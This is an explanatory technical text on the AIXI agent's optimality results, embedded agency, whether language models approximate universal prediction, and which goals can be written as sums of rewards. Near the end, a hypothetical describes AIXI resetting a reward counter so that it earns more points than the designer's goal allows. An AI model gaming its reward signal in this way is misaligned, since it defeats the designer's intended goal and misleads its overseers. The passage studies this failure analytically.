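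As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so no evidence can shift weight from one to the other. Once we rescale the weights to add up to 1, ν has a weight of 1/(1 + ε), or about 0.99 if ε is 0.01. Departing from π earns nothing in ν, so its expected value on a scale from 0 to 1 is at most ε/(1 + ε), slightly less than 0.01. AIXI will therefore follow π whenever it expects π to earn more than 1% of the maximum reward. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior because the prospect of zero reward keeps the agent following π, however arbitrary π is.

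For example, suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake. The policy π gets every third bit right and the others wrong, so its average reward is 1/3. AIXI with a prior that is dogmatic about π will keep averaging 1/3, though it could average 1/2 by tossing a coin. AIXI avoids this only if its horizon is a single step, because it then ignores the later punishment its prior predicts for deviating from π.

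For an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps, they also constructed an indifference prior, under which every policy is optimal. When the agent has two available actions, the prior uses a universal machine that reads the first m bits of each program as a list of which actions to swap before they reach the environment. The mixture gives every possible list equal weight. Averaged over the lists, all sequences of actions lead to the same expected percepts, so AIXI has no reason to prefer any of them.

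These results also mean that the Legg-Hutter intelligence score depends on the choice of universal machine. AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when its intelligence is measured with another. On a suitably chosen machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. We could allow only machines that need just a short interpreter to run programs written for some standard machine. But with ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs an interpreter of at most seven bits, so it would pass this test. We could also require that the standard machine need only a short interpreter to run programs written for the machine being tested. The bound on that interpreter's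 length grows with the complexity of π, so a machine that is dogmatic about a complicated policy might fail, but one that is dogmatic about standing still might pass. Both tests also require someone to choose the standard machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by ranking machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but the ranking he was looking for doesn't exist.

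Universality by itself therefore doesn't ensure sensible behaviour, though this doesn't mean that AIXI would be dogmatic if we defined it with an ordinary programming language. Anyone who claims that AIXI would learn a particular task has to show it for a particular prior, or for all priors that meet a stated condition.

### Optimality that every agent has

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This definition doesn't refer to a prior, so it seems to avoid the problem of choosing a universal Turing machine.

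Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. If policies X and Y first act differently after some history, there is a computable environment that produces that history, then gives a reward of 1 for ever if the agent does what X would do and 0 for ever if it does anything else. X beats Y in that environment, so Y can't be at least as good as X everywhere. AIXI therefore shares this form of optimality with an agent that stands still. The environment in the proof is very simple, so every policy remains Pareto optimal even if the class is narrowed to small, partially observable decision processes.

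### Optimality in the long run

A more demanding criterion requires the agent to eventually do well in whatever environment it is in. At each point, we compare the value of its policy with the highest value that any policy could achieve from there. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this shortfall goes to zero in every environment in the class. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI fails to meet even weaker versions of this criterion in the class of all computable environments.

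Leike and Hutter cite a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that rules out strong asymptotic optimality for any deterministic policy in this class, not only AIXI. This is roughly because an environment can change at any time. An action that has always been useless may become the best one after a million steps, so an agent that stops exploring will miss the change in some environments. But an agent that explores forever will keep choosing bad actions in environments where nothing has changed, and its shortfall will keep jumping up.

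Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average shortfall over time goes to zero, so an agent can keep exploring as long as exploration becomes rare enough. Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp that achieves this for any choice of universal machine. It mostly behaves like AIXI but adds periods of exploration. To meet the criterion, it has to take actions that it already believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

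Michael Cohen and colleagues concluded in 2021 that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments has to try every sequence of actions, including any that are fatal. For any sequence the agent has never tried, some environment fits everything it has seen so far and gives much higher reward for that sequence. An agent that always avoids the sequence will do badly in that environment. Some variants of AIXI leave risky exploration to a human mentor, so they have to give up the general guarantee of asymptotic optimality.

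Leike and Hutter point out that the criterion is also too easy to meet, because an agent can satisfy it by entering a trap. Once the agent in environment C has taken action 2, no policy can earn any reward. The best achievable value is zero, so the agent has no shortfall and counts as optimal from then on, even though its own action put all reward out of reach.

Better guarantees exist for narrower classes of environments. A Bayesian agent of AIXI's type is strongly asymptotically optimal if the environment is a Markov decision process in which the agent can always get back to any state, and if the agent looks further and further ahead as it ages. Under these conditions, no mistake is permanent and exploring always becomes worthwhile eventually. The cleaning robot's room might come close to being such an environment, but not if the robot can fall down the stairs.

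Leike and Hutter concluded that every remaining optimality result for AIXI was either trivial or dependent on the choice of machine. AIXI is Bayes-optimal under its own prior. *From AGI to ASI* claims only this, and states that AIXI doesn't achieve the highest reward in every individual environment.

### An agent missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI's prediction guarantees require a grain of truth, which AIXI has as long as the rest of the world is computable. That condition fails if the world contains a second AIXI. If the two play a repeated game, the second is part of the first's environment, and no program can calculate what it will do. The bound on AIXI's prediction errors depends on the length of the shortest program for the environment, so it doesn't apply when no such program exists. Adding AIXI to the list of hypotheses does not easily solve the problem, because an agent that plans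 over the longer list is usually more complex than anything on it.

The second difficulty is that AIXI's definition puts a fixed boundary between agent and world, while a real agent is a physical part of the world. Its policy is the output of a computer that has a location, uses electricity and can break.

Rob Bensinger, Nate Soares, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant have all argued that this is a serious flaw in AIXI as a model of real agents. In a well-known form of the objection, called the anvil problem, AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer because none of its hypotheses describes that computer as the source of its actions. Suppose AIXI controls the cleaning robot from a computer in the same room and wants to free a wall socket for the vacuum cleaner. If it unplugs the computer, it can take no further actions. But every program in AIXI's mixture receives the next action as an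 input from outside, so no program can represent unplugging the computer as preventing AIXI from choosing its next action.

AIXI can still represent something that resembles death. Environment models in the mixture may assign some probability to producing no further percept. This is called semimeasure loss, and Leike and Hutter mention the agent's death as one possible interpretation of it. In their definition of value, an agent receives no reward after its percepts stop, and no outcome can be worse than that because rewards are never negative. AIXI could also believe that pulling the plug leads to zero reward forever, or that its actions will stop having any effect. If it gives enough weight to any of these beliefs, it will not pull the plug.

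The dispute is therefore about whether AIXI would come to hold such beliefs. Cole Wyeth has defended AIXI against this objection, and the most plausible defence is that AIXI can learn about its own fragility indirectly. For example, the picture goes dark when a camera cable comes loose, and commands to move do nothing when the battery in the wheels runs down. Programs in which AIXI's percepts and the effects of its actions depend on physical equipment will predict these failures, and programs without this dependence will lose weight. Many of the surviving programs will also predict that all reward ends when the main computer loses power.

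This expectation is reasonable, but nothing guarantees it. AIXI has never pulled the plug before, so a program in which cleaning continues after the plug comes out fits the past equally well. The relative weight of the two predictions depends on the lengths of the programs, and hence on the universal machine. The harmless accidents also have to come before the fatal one. The anvil problem shows that AIXI's theory doesn't guarantee that it would protect its own hardware, not that AIXI would destroy it. AIXI may pull the plug if it gives too little weight to fatal outcomes, but if it gives them too much, it will behave like the agent that never tries action 2.

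### Putting the agent back into the world

The problem of several AIXIs has a mathematical solution, which Benja Fallenstein and colleagues made possible in 2015 with reflective oracles. An oracle is a hypothetical component that answers questions no ordinary program can. A program can ask a reflective oracle whether another program will output 1 with a probability above some threshold, even if that program also consults the oracle.

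This could lead to a paradox, because a program could query the oracle about its own output and then output the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction because it can answer at random when the true probability is exactly at the threshold. If the program outputs 1 with probability one half and the oracle answers its query with a fair coin toss, the oracle's answers are consistent with the program's behavior.

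A version of AIXI that plans over all programs with access to the oracle is itself one of those programs. Each agent therefore has a "grain of truth" about the others, meaning that it gives their actual behavior a nonzero prior probability. But the oracle is incomputable, so this shows only that the idea of several ideal agents predicting one another is coherent. The construction also leaves each agent outside the environment it is reasoning about.

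Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles in their embedded framework, whose hypotheses are whole universes that contain the agent. If the true universe has positive weight, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, even if the future doesn't resemble the past. The framework thus restores the grain of truth for an agent that is part of its own world.

Being embedded in its environment also changes how an agent makes decisions. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two identical copies of an agent each decide whether to cooperate. Each copy would do better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Under standard game theory, each copy should defect, because neither copy's choice can affect the other's. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, so it expects that if it cooperates,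 its copy will too.

Real agents are rarely exact copies, but Meulemans and colleagues argue that many will be similar, because they share an origin, like several systems built on one base model, or because they have found the same solution to a similar task. A prior that favours short programs also favours similarity, because a universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents end up close to an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs. These beliefs, which may be mistaken, include how its behaviour is correlated with that of others. Philosophers still disagree about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence of what others will do.

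Unlike AIXI's hypotheses, a hypothesis about a whole universe can include a computer that stops producing actions once it is unplugged. The agent would still have to give that hypothesis enough weight before it had ever seen this happen.

### Do language models approximate universal prediction?

AIXI would be a more relevant model of existing systems if large neural networks made predictions in roughly the way its learning half does. Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train networks to do this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They ran random programs with a time limit and trained neural networks to predict the output, so that a network would learn to predict a new sequence roughly as Solomonoff's mixture would. Others make the stronger claim that ordinary training on internet text already has this effect.

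Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a theoretical reason to expect something of the kind. They start from the fact that data alone never determine a prediction. Suppose a function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, and we have seen it take 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The 19^16 functions that fit are split equally between the 19 possible values at 0. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0 because they prefer simple rules. Past experience can't justify this preference, because "what worked before will work again" is another prediction of the same type. If language models do well on new problems, they must have started with a suitable bias.

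One proposal is that the right bias favours programs that are short given everything the learner can already access, such as software libraries, stored data and the web. It comes with a proof that, up to a constant, a rival can outperform a Solomonoff predictor with this access by n bits only if the rival's code already contains at least n bits of information about the data that the learner lacked. Such access also makes the choice of universal machine less arbitrary, because a learner with access to a better machine can use that one instead.

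The evidence that real networks have such a bias is weaker, and Ebtekar and colleagues call it preliminary. One result they cite is that a disproportionate share of wide networks with randomly chosen weights compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute, so a random search for weights that fit the data tends to find a simple solution. Narrow networks resemble short programs in some ways, but nobody has shown that the bias extends to short programs in general, or that practical training methods preserve it. Ebtekar and colleagues also add a caveat to the experiment by Grau-Moya and colleagues. A network can fit the training sequences, even ones from random programs, and still do anything on new ones, so its success on new sequences must come partly from a bias it had before training.

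Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reject the stronger claim about ordinary training. Language models learn by minimising the average of −log Q(x), where Q(x) is the probability that the model gives to the text x. If the texts come from a distribution P, this average is equal to

H(P) + D(P‖Q)

Here H(P) is a property of the data that the model can't change, and D(P‖Q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The expression is smallest when Q = P. It doesn't involve programs or weights of 2^(−ℓ), so low prediction error doesn't imply that a model weighs explanations by their length. More computing power brings the model closer to the same target.

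This argument is correct but limited. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could learn something like Solomonoff's method, but deny that the training objective guarantees it. Ebtekar and colleagues would agree, since they also look for the source of the bias outside the training data. The two groups disagree about what trained networks actually do.

Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of digits from a known set of 177,591 programs. They compared the models with a simple rule that ignores the complexity of the programs. A Bayesian mixture that gives such a rule a weight of 0.1 can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it. After 24 symbols, the best model was already 4.5 bits behind the rule and the median model was 36.5 bits behind. Over 256 symbols, the three closest models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind,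 while others kept falling further behind.

This counts against the idea that any language model is a good universal predictor, but the threshold of 3.32 bits is somewhat arbitrary. A universal predictor only has to stay within a fixed number of bits of the simple rule, and that number depends on the weight it gives the rule. A gap of 7 to 13 bits would fit a weight between 1/128 and 1/8,192, so the three best models behaved as a mixture might, at least for 256 symbols. The models were also much smaller than the largest in use, and digit sequences are unlike most of the text they were trained on. Zenil and colleagues make a partial exception for recent frontier systems such as Fable and Astra, which they no longer regard as purely statistical language models. The claim that pretraining approximates Solomonoff's method is therefore unproven in general and doubtful for the models they tested.

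An agent with a perfect universal predictor could still fail in the ways described above. Ebtekar and colleagues' theorem covers predictions of the data an agent receives, and the agent's own actions help determine what data it receives. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior predicts its percepts very well as long as it follows its doctrine, and the agent that never tries action 2 predicts every reward it gets. Both could miss a lot of reward and still pass any test of prediction on the data they collect.

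## Which goals can be written as a sum of rewards

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number, called the reward, that an agent receives over time. If this reward hypothesis is true, building an agent to maximise an expected sum of rewards doesn't restrict the goals it can have.

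In 2021 David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues argued in "Reward is enough" that we can understand intelligence and all its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. This claim is about where abilities such as perception and language come from, whereas Sutton's hypothesis is about which goals a designer can express. Either could be true without the other. For instance, a simple reward might produce a very capable agent even if many human goals can't be written as rewards.

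*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact conditions a goal must meet for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. These conditions depend mainly on how much of the past a reward may take into account.

### From preferences to rewards

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over finite histories. The environment only limits which histories can occur and is not part of the goal. One policy is better than another if, from some length onwards, the histories it produces are always preferable. This definition covers goals with a deadline and goals that go on indefinitely.

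If the preferences satisfy the four axioms of expected utility, there is a utility function u on histories, and we can set the utility of the empty history to 0. Suppose the history so far is h and the next step, one observation and one action, is x. We can define the reward for x as the change in utility that it brings:

r(x; h) = u(h followed by x) − u(h)

The undiscounted sum of these rewards equals the utility u of the complete history, because each intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and so cancels.

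The owner of the cleaning robot wants a clean floor at six and at most three hours of vacuuming. If we give every unfinished day a utility of 0, the robot receives a reward of 0 in each of the first seven hours and either 1 or 0 in the last. Unlike the sensor's rewards, these reproduce the owner's utility for all four days in the earlier table. But whoever assigns the last reward has to know how many hours the vacuum has run.

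Sutton's hypothesis is therefore almost trivially true for preferences that satisfy the four axioms, if rewards may depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues point out that calculating such a reward generally requires a complete memory of the past, so a bounded agent or observer may be unable to do it. It is harder to determine when a Markov reward is enough.

### The fifth axiom

Suppose we put the same step x in front of two histories, A and B. A Markov reward gives x the same number in both cases, so x can't affect which of the two is better. It can only change how much the difference between A and B matters, because both now come one step later. In symbols,

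u(xA) − u(xB) = γ(x) [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(x) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues call this requirement temporal γ-indifference and add it to the other four axioms. They state it without utilities, as indifference between two lotteries. If γ(x) is 1 and a fair coin decides between A and B, for example, the agent must not care which of the two histories has x added to the front.

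If we let B be the empty history and write r(x) for the utility of x alone, the equation becomes

u(xA) = r(x) + γ(x) u(A)

Applying it again to A, and then to the rest of A, turns the utility of any history into a discounted sum of rewards that each depend on a single step. Bowling and colleagues prove in their Markov Reward Theorem that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward and some discount of this kind represent them.

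The preferences also determine the discount, γ. If γ is 1 everywhere, the agent maximises total or average reward. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a value of 0 ends an episode, because nothing after that step counts. The rewards are unique except for their scale. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the ranking of histories with the same number of steps, but it could change the ranking of histories with different lengths.

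In 2022, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proposed a simpler rule, which requires that adding the same step to the front of two histories never reverses their order. Bowling and colleagues prove that this rule is equivalent to the fifth axiom if γ may also be greater than 1.

### Pressing a button exactly once

Suppose an agent can press a button or wait at each step, and its goal is to press the button exactly once. A history with one press has utility 1, and any other history has utility 0.

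Let A be a history with one press and B a history with none. A is better than B by 1. If we add a press to the front of both, A has two presses and B has one, so B is better by 1. The discount γ for a press would therefore have to be −1, which the axiom doesn't allow.

Negative discounts wouldn't help either. A press followed by nothing has utility 1, so r(press) must be 1. Let C be a history with two presses, which has utility 0. The equation then gives a press followed by C a utility of 1 + (−1) × 0 = 1, but that history contains three presses and should have utility 0.

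Other goals about the same button cause no difficulty. In the table, waiting always has a reward of 0 and a discount of 1.

| Goal | Reward for a press | Discount after a press |
|---|---|---|
| Press as often as possible | 1 | 1 |
| Press at least once | 1 | 0 |
| Never press | −1 | 0 |
| Press exactly once | None works | None works |

An agent whose goal is to press at least once can forget the past after the first press, because nothing it does later matters, but an agent whose goal is to press exactly once has to remember that it has already pressed.

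We can repair the reward by adding a counter of past presses to the state, with the values "none", "one" and "more". The first press earns +1, the second earns −1, and any further press earns 0. The total is 1 after exactly one press and 0 otherwise. These rewards are the same as the history-based rewards r(x; h), but they are now Markov because the state contains the only fact about the past that they depend on.

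The counter is a simple example of a reward machine, a device that Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018. As *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) explains, a reward machine has a finite set of internal states. Events in the environment move it between these states, and its current state and the latest event determine the reward.

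### What the extra state costs

Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) turned this repair into a general method in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*. The method applies to tasks that produce a number at each step, where the designer wants to maximise something other than the sum of these numbers. It sets the reward at each step equal to the change in the objective and adds whatever memory is needed to calculate that change.

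If the objective is the largest number so far, it can be written as a sum of rewards if the agent remembers the current record. Each reward is the amount by which the record rises, so the numbers 3, 5, 2, 7 become the rewards 3, 2, 0, 2, which add up to 7. For the Sharpe ratio, a measure of investment performance that divides the average gain by its standard deviation, it is enough to remember three numbers: the average, the average of the squares, and the count.

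Nägele and colleagues tested the method in a simulated spacecraft landing in which the agent lost points for its highest speed. This agent consistently found a better trade-off between speed and the other goals than an agent penalised at every step for the square of its speed. In a stock-trading task, training on the exact Sharpe ratio gave an average ratio of 13.33 in the training years, compared with 10.51 for the usual approximation. In the test years, the two agents scored about the same, at 0.51 and 0.53. The method let the agents optimise the intended objective, but a high Sharpe ratio on past prices was a poor guide to the ratio on future prices.

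Other goals need far more memory. To reward a robot for visiting each of 20 rooms at least once, in any order, the state has to record which rooms the robot has visited, and there are 2^20 (about a million) possible records. If any detail of the past might matter, the only safe choice is to keep the entire history. With four possible combinations of action and observation per hour, an eight-hour day has 65,536 possible histories, and each additional hour multiplies this number by four. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, therefore doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning. A finite reward machine can't express every computable goal. For example, it can't always check whether an agent has pressed two buttons equally often, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit.

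An agent whose preferences depend on the full history can sometimes still plan backward from the end. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives conditions under which such preferences can be calculated recursively over a finite horizon. But the recursion runs over histories, which never repeat, so the agent can't reuse what it has learned.

The agent may also be unable to see the added state. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) studies environments in which a finite automaton summarises the past and determines the probabilities of the next observation, which can include a reward. The agent has to work out the automaton's state from its own actions and observations. If only the agent can press the button, it can work out the added state from its own record.

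Suppose that a neighbour may already have pressed the button once, unseen by the agent, and that the goal concerns the total number of presses. The designer can watch the button and send the correct reward. Bowling and colleagues cover this case by defining preferences over the designer's observations instead of the agent's. But the agent doesn't know whether its first press will earn +1 or −1. If it assigns probability q to the neighbour having pressed, its expected reward for one press is (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q, so it should press only if q is below one half. The agent may therefore fail to achieve the goal even though the reward expresses it perfectly.

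### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel and colleagues study which tasks a designer can communicate to a learning agent through a Markov reward when the state is fixed in advance. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories of a fixed length. For each kind, they prove that some environments contain tasks that no Markov reward can express.

One such task in a grid world is to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A smaller example has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. Suppose the environment alternates between the two states whatever the agent does. The value of a policy is then the sum of one part that depends on its action in state 1 and another that depends on its action in state 2. If V(1, 2) is the value of taking action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in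 state 2, it follows that

V(1, 2) + V(2, 1) = V(1, 1) + V(2, 2)

The two acceptable policies are on the left and the two unacceptable ones are on the right. The totals on the two sides are equal, so no reward can make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, overstate the result by implying that every finite environment contains such a task. In an environment with only one state, a reward can pick out any set of actions as the best. But inexpressible tasks don't seem to be rare. Abel and colleagues tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. Sets of very different policies were harder to express than sets of similar ones.

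"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" also gives an efficient algorithm that takes a known, finite environment and a task, and either produces a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The algorithm compares how often each policy is expected to visit each state, then solves a set of linear inequalities for the rewards.

Bowling and colleagues reply that the two-state task violates the fifth axiom, because whether an action is good in one state depends on what the agent did in the other. Recording the earlier action in the state removes the violation, just as the counter does for the button. They also argue that a goal defined as a list of acceptable policies leaves the agent with little to do except carry out the list. This is a fair objection to defining every goal that way, but designers often care how an agent reaches a result. For example, they may want it to use the same route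 every day, which is an easy rule to understand even if its reward depends on a record of earlier routes.

Whether a goal can be written as a sum of rewards depends largely on how we define success. If a task is just one policy that maps each state to an action, a Markov reward can always make that policy optimal, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. The designer can reward the action the policy would take in each state. Skalse and Abate consider this definition too weak because real learning algorithms rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly.

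### Fixed discounts

The counter made the button reward Markov, but we added up the rewards without discounting. With a fixed discount factor of 0.99, a single press at step 101 is worth 0.37. An agent that presses at step 1 and again at step 51 earns 1 − 0.61 = 0.39, so it ranks above the agent that presses once at step 101, although the goal was to press exactly once. The best policy is still to press once, immediately, but discounting changes the order of the others.

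Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example of preferences that no Markov reward with a fixed discount factor can represent. An agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back up. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0, and the high path 50. Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes with jumps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the best policy give staying on the low path a value of −30 and staying on the middle path a value of −20, which reverses their order. The same happens for every fixed γ in [0, 1).

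Pitis shows that these odd-looking utilities satisfy seven reasonable axioms: four for expected utility and three for planning over time. One planning axiom requires that an agent rank future plans the same way just before and just after it takes an action. Together, the axioms lead to a discount that depends on the state and action and can exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the distant future eventually counts for less.

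A fixed discount can still identify the best policy. If U* is the utility of acting optimally, Pitis sets the reward to

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ E[U*(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. For any γ below 1, the best policy under this reward is also the best under the original utility, and the two values are equal. To write the reward down, however, the designer has to know U*, which means having already solved the problem. Worse policies may also appear in the wrong order, as on the cliff. Pitis considers this potentially serious, because every real agent may be too limited to find the optimum.

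### Several objectives, risk, and what could have happened

Skalse and Abate study three types of goal that designers might well want and prove that Markov rewards can't express most of them.

With several objectives, a single reward can only express a weighted sum. Suppose three policies for the cleaning robot score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for cleanliness and quiet. An owner who judges each policy by its worse score prefers the third. But with any positive weights, at least one of the first two has a higher weighted sum than the third. A single reward also can't express strict priorities among objectives, except in trivial cases.

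Adding memory doesn't always help, because some of these goals violate the original four axioms. Bowling and colleagues show this for goals with a constraint on an average. Suppose the owner wants as much cleaning as possible with an average of at most two hours of noise a day. A loud day has a cleaning score of 10 and four hours of noise, a moderate day scores 6 with two hours, and a silent day scores 0 with none. The owner prefers the moderate day to the loud one because the loud one breaks the limit. Suppose a coin flip then replaces either plan with a silent day half of the time. The loud plan now averages two hours of noise and a score of 5, which is better than the moderate plan's 3. Mixing both options with the same third one reverses the preference, which the independence axiom forbids. No utility function on individual days represents this goal, so no history-based reward does either.

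A risk-averse agent might prefer a certain return of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model this with a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable histories in the same order must have returns that differ only in scale and by an added constant. No Markov reward therefore has a return equal to the square root or logarithm of another's. The square root of the total is still a utility on histories, though, so a Markov reward can express it if the running total is added to the state. Without discounting, the first 5 points then earn a reward of √5, or about 2.24, and the next 5 earn only √10 − √5, or about 0.93.

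Penalising the variance across possible outcomes also violates independence. Suppose an agent subtracts four times the variance from the average. It prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0, but an even chance of 1 or 0 scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, which is worse than a certain 0. Bowling and colleagues discuss a two-step task with a variance penalty and attribute the failure to a violation of the fifth axiom, which extra state can repair. Adding state is enough to find the best policy in their example, but it can't turn a variance penalty in general into a sum of rewards. The Sharpe ratio in the trading experiment avoids this problem because it measures variation within a single history.

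Skalse and Abate call their third type of goal modal, because it concerns what is possible as well as what happens. For example, a robot might be required to always be able to return to where it started. If the designer knows the environment, an ordinary reward can penalise every trap, meaning every state from which there is no way back. But different buildings have different traps. Skalse and Abate prove that no single Markov reward expresses such a goal in every environment, unless the goal doesn't really depend on the environment. The designer would therefore have to identify the traps in advance, although reinforcement learning is largely meant to let the agent learn about an environment that the designer doesn't fully know.

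Specialised algorithms exist for many of these goals. Abel and Ho list alternatives to Markov rewards, including constraints, strict priorities and temporal logic (a formal language for statements such as "eventually A, and never B before then"). They argue that Markov rewards are popular partly because they suit the efficient step-by-step calculations that most planning and learning algorithms rely on.

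### Finite and infinite time

Much of the early theoretical work on AI safety concerned agents with utility functions, while most practical work used rewards. In his 2018 post *Utility versus Reward function*, Stuart Armstrong examined whether results about one kind of agent carry over to the other. In the post, a reward depends on the agent's history of actions and observations, while a utility depends on the state of the world, which includes that history.

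With a finite horizon, reward sums and utility functions over possible worlds are equivalent. To turn rewards into a utility function, we assign each possible world the sum of the rewards the agent receives in it. To turn a utility function into rewards, we choose any reference policy and calculate, at each step, the expected utility if the agent follows that policy from then on. The reward for that step is the change in this expectation. Different reference policies give different rewards, but the agent's choices stay the same.

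With an infinite horizon, every bounded, discounted reward corresponds to a bounded utility, but some bounded utilities have no corresponding reward. In Armstrong's example, the agent has two actions, a and b, and the utility is 1 if it never chooses b and 0 otherwise. If the reference policy always chooses b, the expected utility is always 0, so every reward is 0 and the agent has no reason to avoid b.

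This example is a problem for only one choice of reference policy. If the reference policy always chooses a, the expected utility starts at 1 and drops to 0 the first time the agent chooses b, so the agent loses a point for its first b. This expresses the goal well.

No bounded, discounted reward can express the goal of pressing a button infinitely often. Suppose the agent presses forever in one history, and a second history is identical for the first n steps but has no presses afterward. The difference between their discounted returns becomes arbitrarily small as n grows, but their utilities always differ by 1, because a history has utility 1 if it contains infinitely many presses and 0 otherwise. *Utility versus Reward function* shows that even when a utility has a corresponding reward, that reward may have to grow without limit to offset the discount.

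The equivalence also assumes an agent that calculates every expectation exactly. AIXI does this by definition, but real systems don't.

### What AIXI's rewards leave out

Most of these limits don't apply to AIXI. Both its environments and its choices can depend on the whole history, so its rewards don't have to be Markov and it needs no separate counter. For example, an environment can give AIXI the goal of pressing a button exactly once by sending a reward of 2 for the first press, 0 for the second and 1 at every other step. These are the rewards from the earlier example with 1 added to each, because Hutter doesn't allow negative rewards. Over a life of eight steps, pressing once earns a total of 9 and anything else earns 8.

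A sum of rewards can even express modal goals if whoever sends the rewards knows where the traps are. It still cannot express goals that violate the expected utility axioms, or goals whose achievement cannot be determined in finite time.

AIXI's more important limitation is that its reward comes from outside. Armstrong points out that an agent can act to raise expected utility but never receives any utility. In his conversion, the agent calculates the reward from a utility function it already has. AIXI has no such function and can only predict the rewards it will receive.

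Suppose a counter on the wall calculates the reward for the button, and AIXI finds a way to reset the counter. In the version without the added 1, pressing once earns 1 point, while pressing, resetting and pressing again earns 2. A utility function on the history would give the double press 0, because the history still contains two presses. The designer's rule for calculating rewards expressed the goal correctly, but AIXI maximises the numbers the counter sends.

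## AIXI with a utility function in place of rewards

AIXI could exploit the counter on the wall because it was maximising the counter's output rather than the rule the designer had in mind. The designer could instead build that rule into the agent, as in the version of AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter defined in December 2025. This version follows the policy with the highest expected value of a utility function u that the designer supplies. It needs no rewards, so its percepts can be observations alone.

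If the agent runs for a fixed number of steps m, the utility function u(a₁e₁…aₘeₘ) replaces the reward sum (rₜ + … + rₘ) in Hutter's formula, and the prior, the updating and the alternating maxima and sums stay the same. The reward sum can start at step t because past rewards are the same for every plan. A utility function might not separate into past and future terms, so its input must be the whole history.

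With an open-ended lifetime, the interaction may go on forever, or the environment may stop sending percepts at some point. Wyeth and Hutter therefore let u assign a number to every infinite history and to every finite one. A policy π and the mixture ξ together determine a probability for each way the interaction can go, including each point at which it can stop, and these probabilities add up to 1. The value of the policy is

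V(π) = E[u(h)],

where h is the complete history, finite or infinite. This is ordinary expected utility, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

For the cleaning robot, u could be 1 if the sensor reads "clean" at six and the vacuum has run for at most three hours, and 0 otherwise. The history records the sensor reading and the running time, but not whether the floor is clean.

### Agents that want knowledge

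Researchers had already tried particular replacements for reward. Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposes value learners, agents that start out uncertain which utility function is right. They assign a probability to each candidate function, update these probabilities as evidence arrives, and maximise the probability-weighted average utility. If the robot assigns a 70% probability to its owner caring most about dirt and 30% to her caring most about noise, a complaint about the vacuum should change these probabilities.

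Laurent Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) removes the teacher and gives the agent the goal of exploring its world. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes a version in which the utility of a history is the negative of the probability that the agent's prior gave it, and only the history at the last step counts. The agent therefore prefers histories that it thought unlikely.

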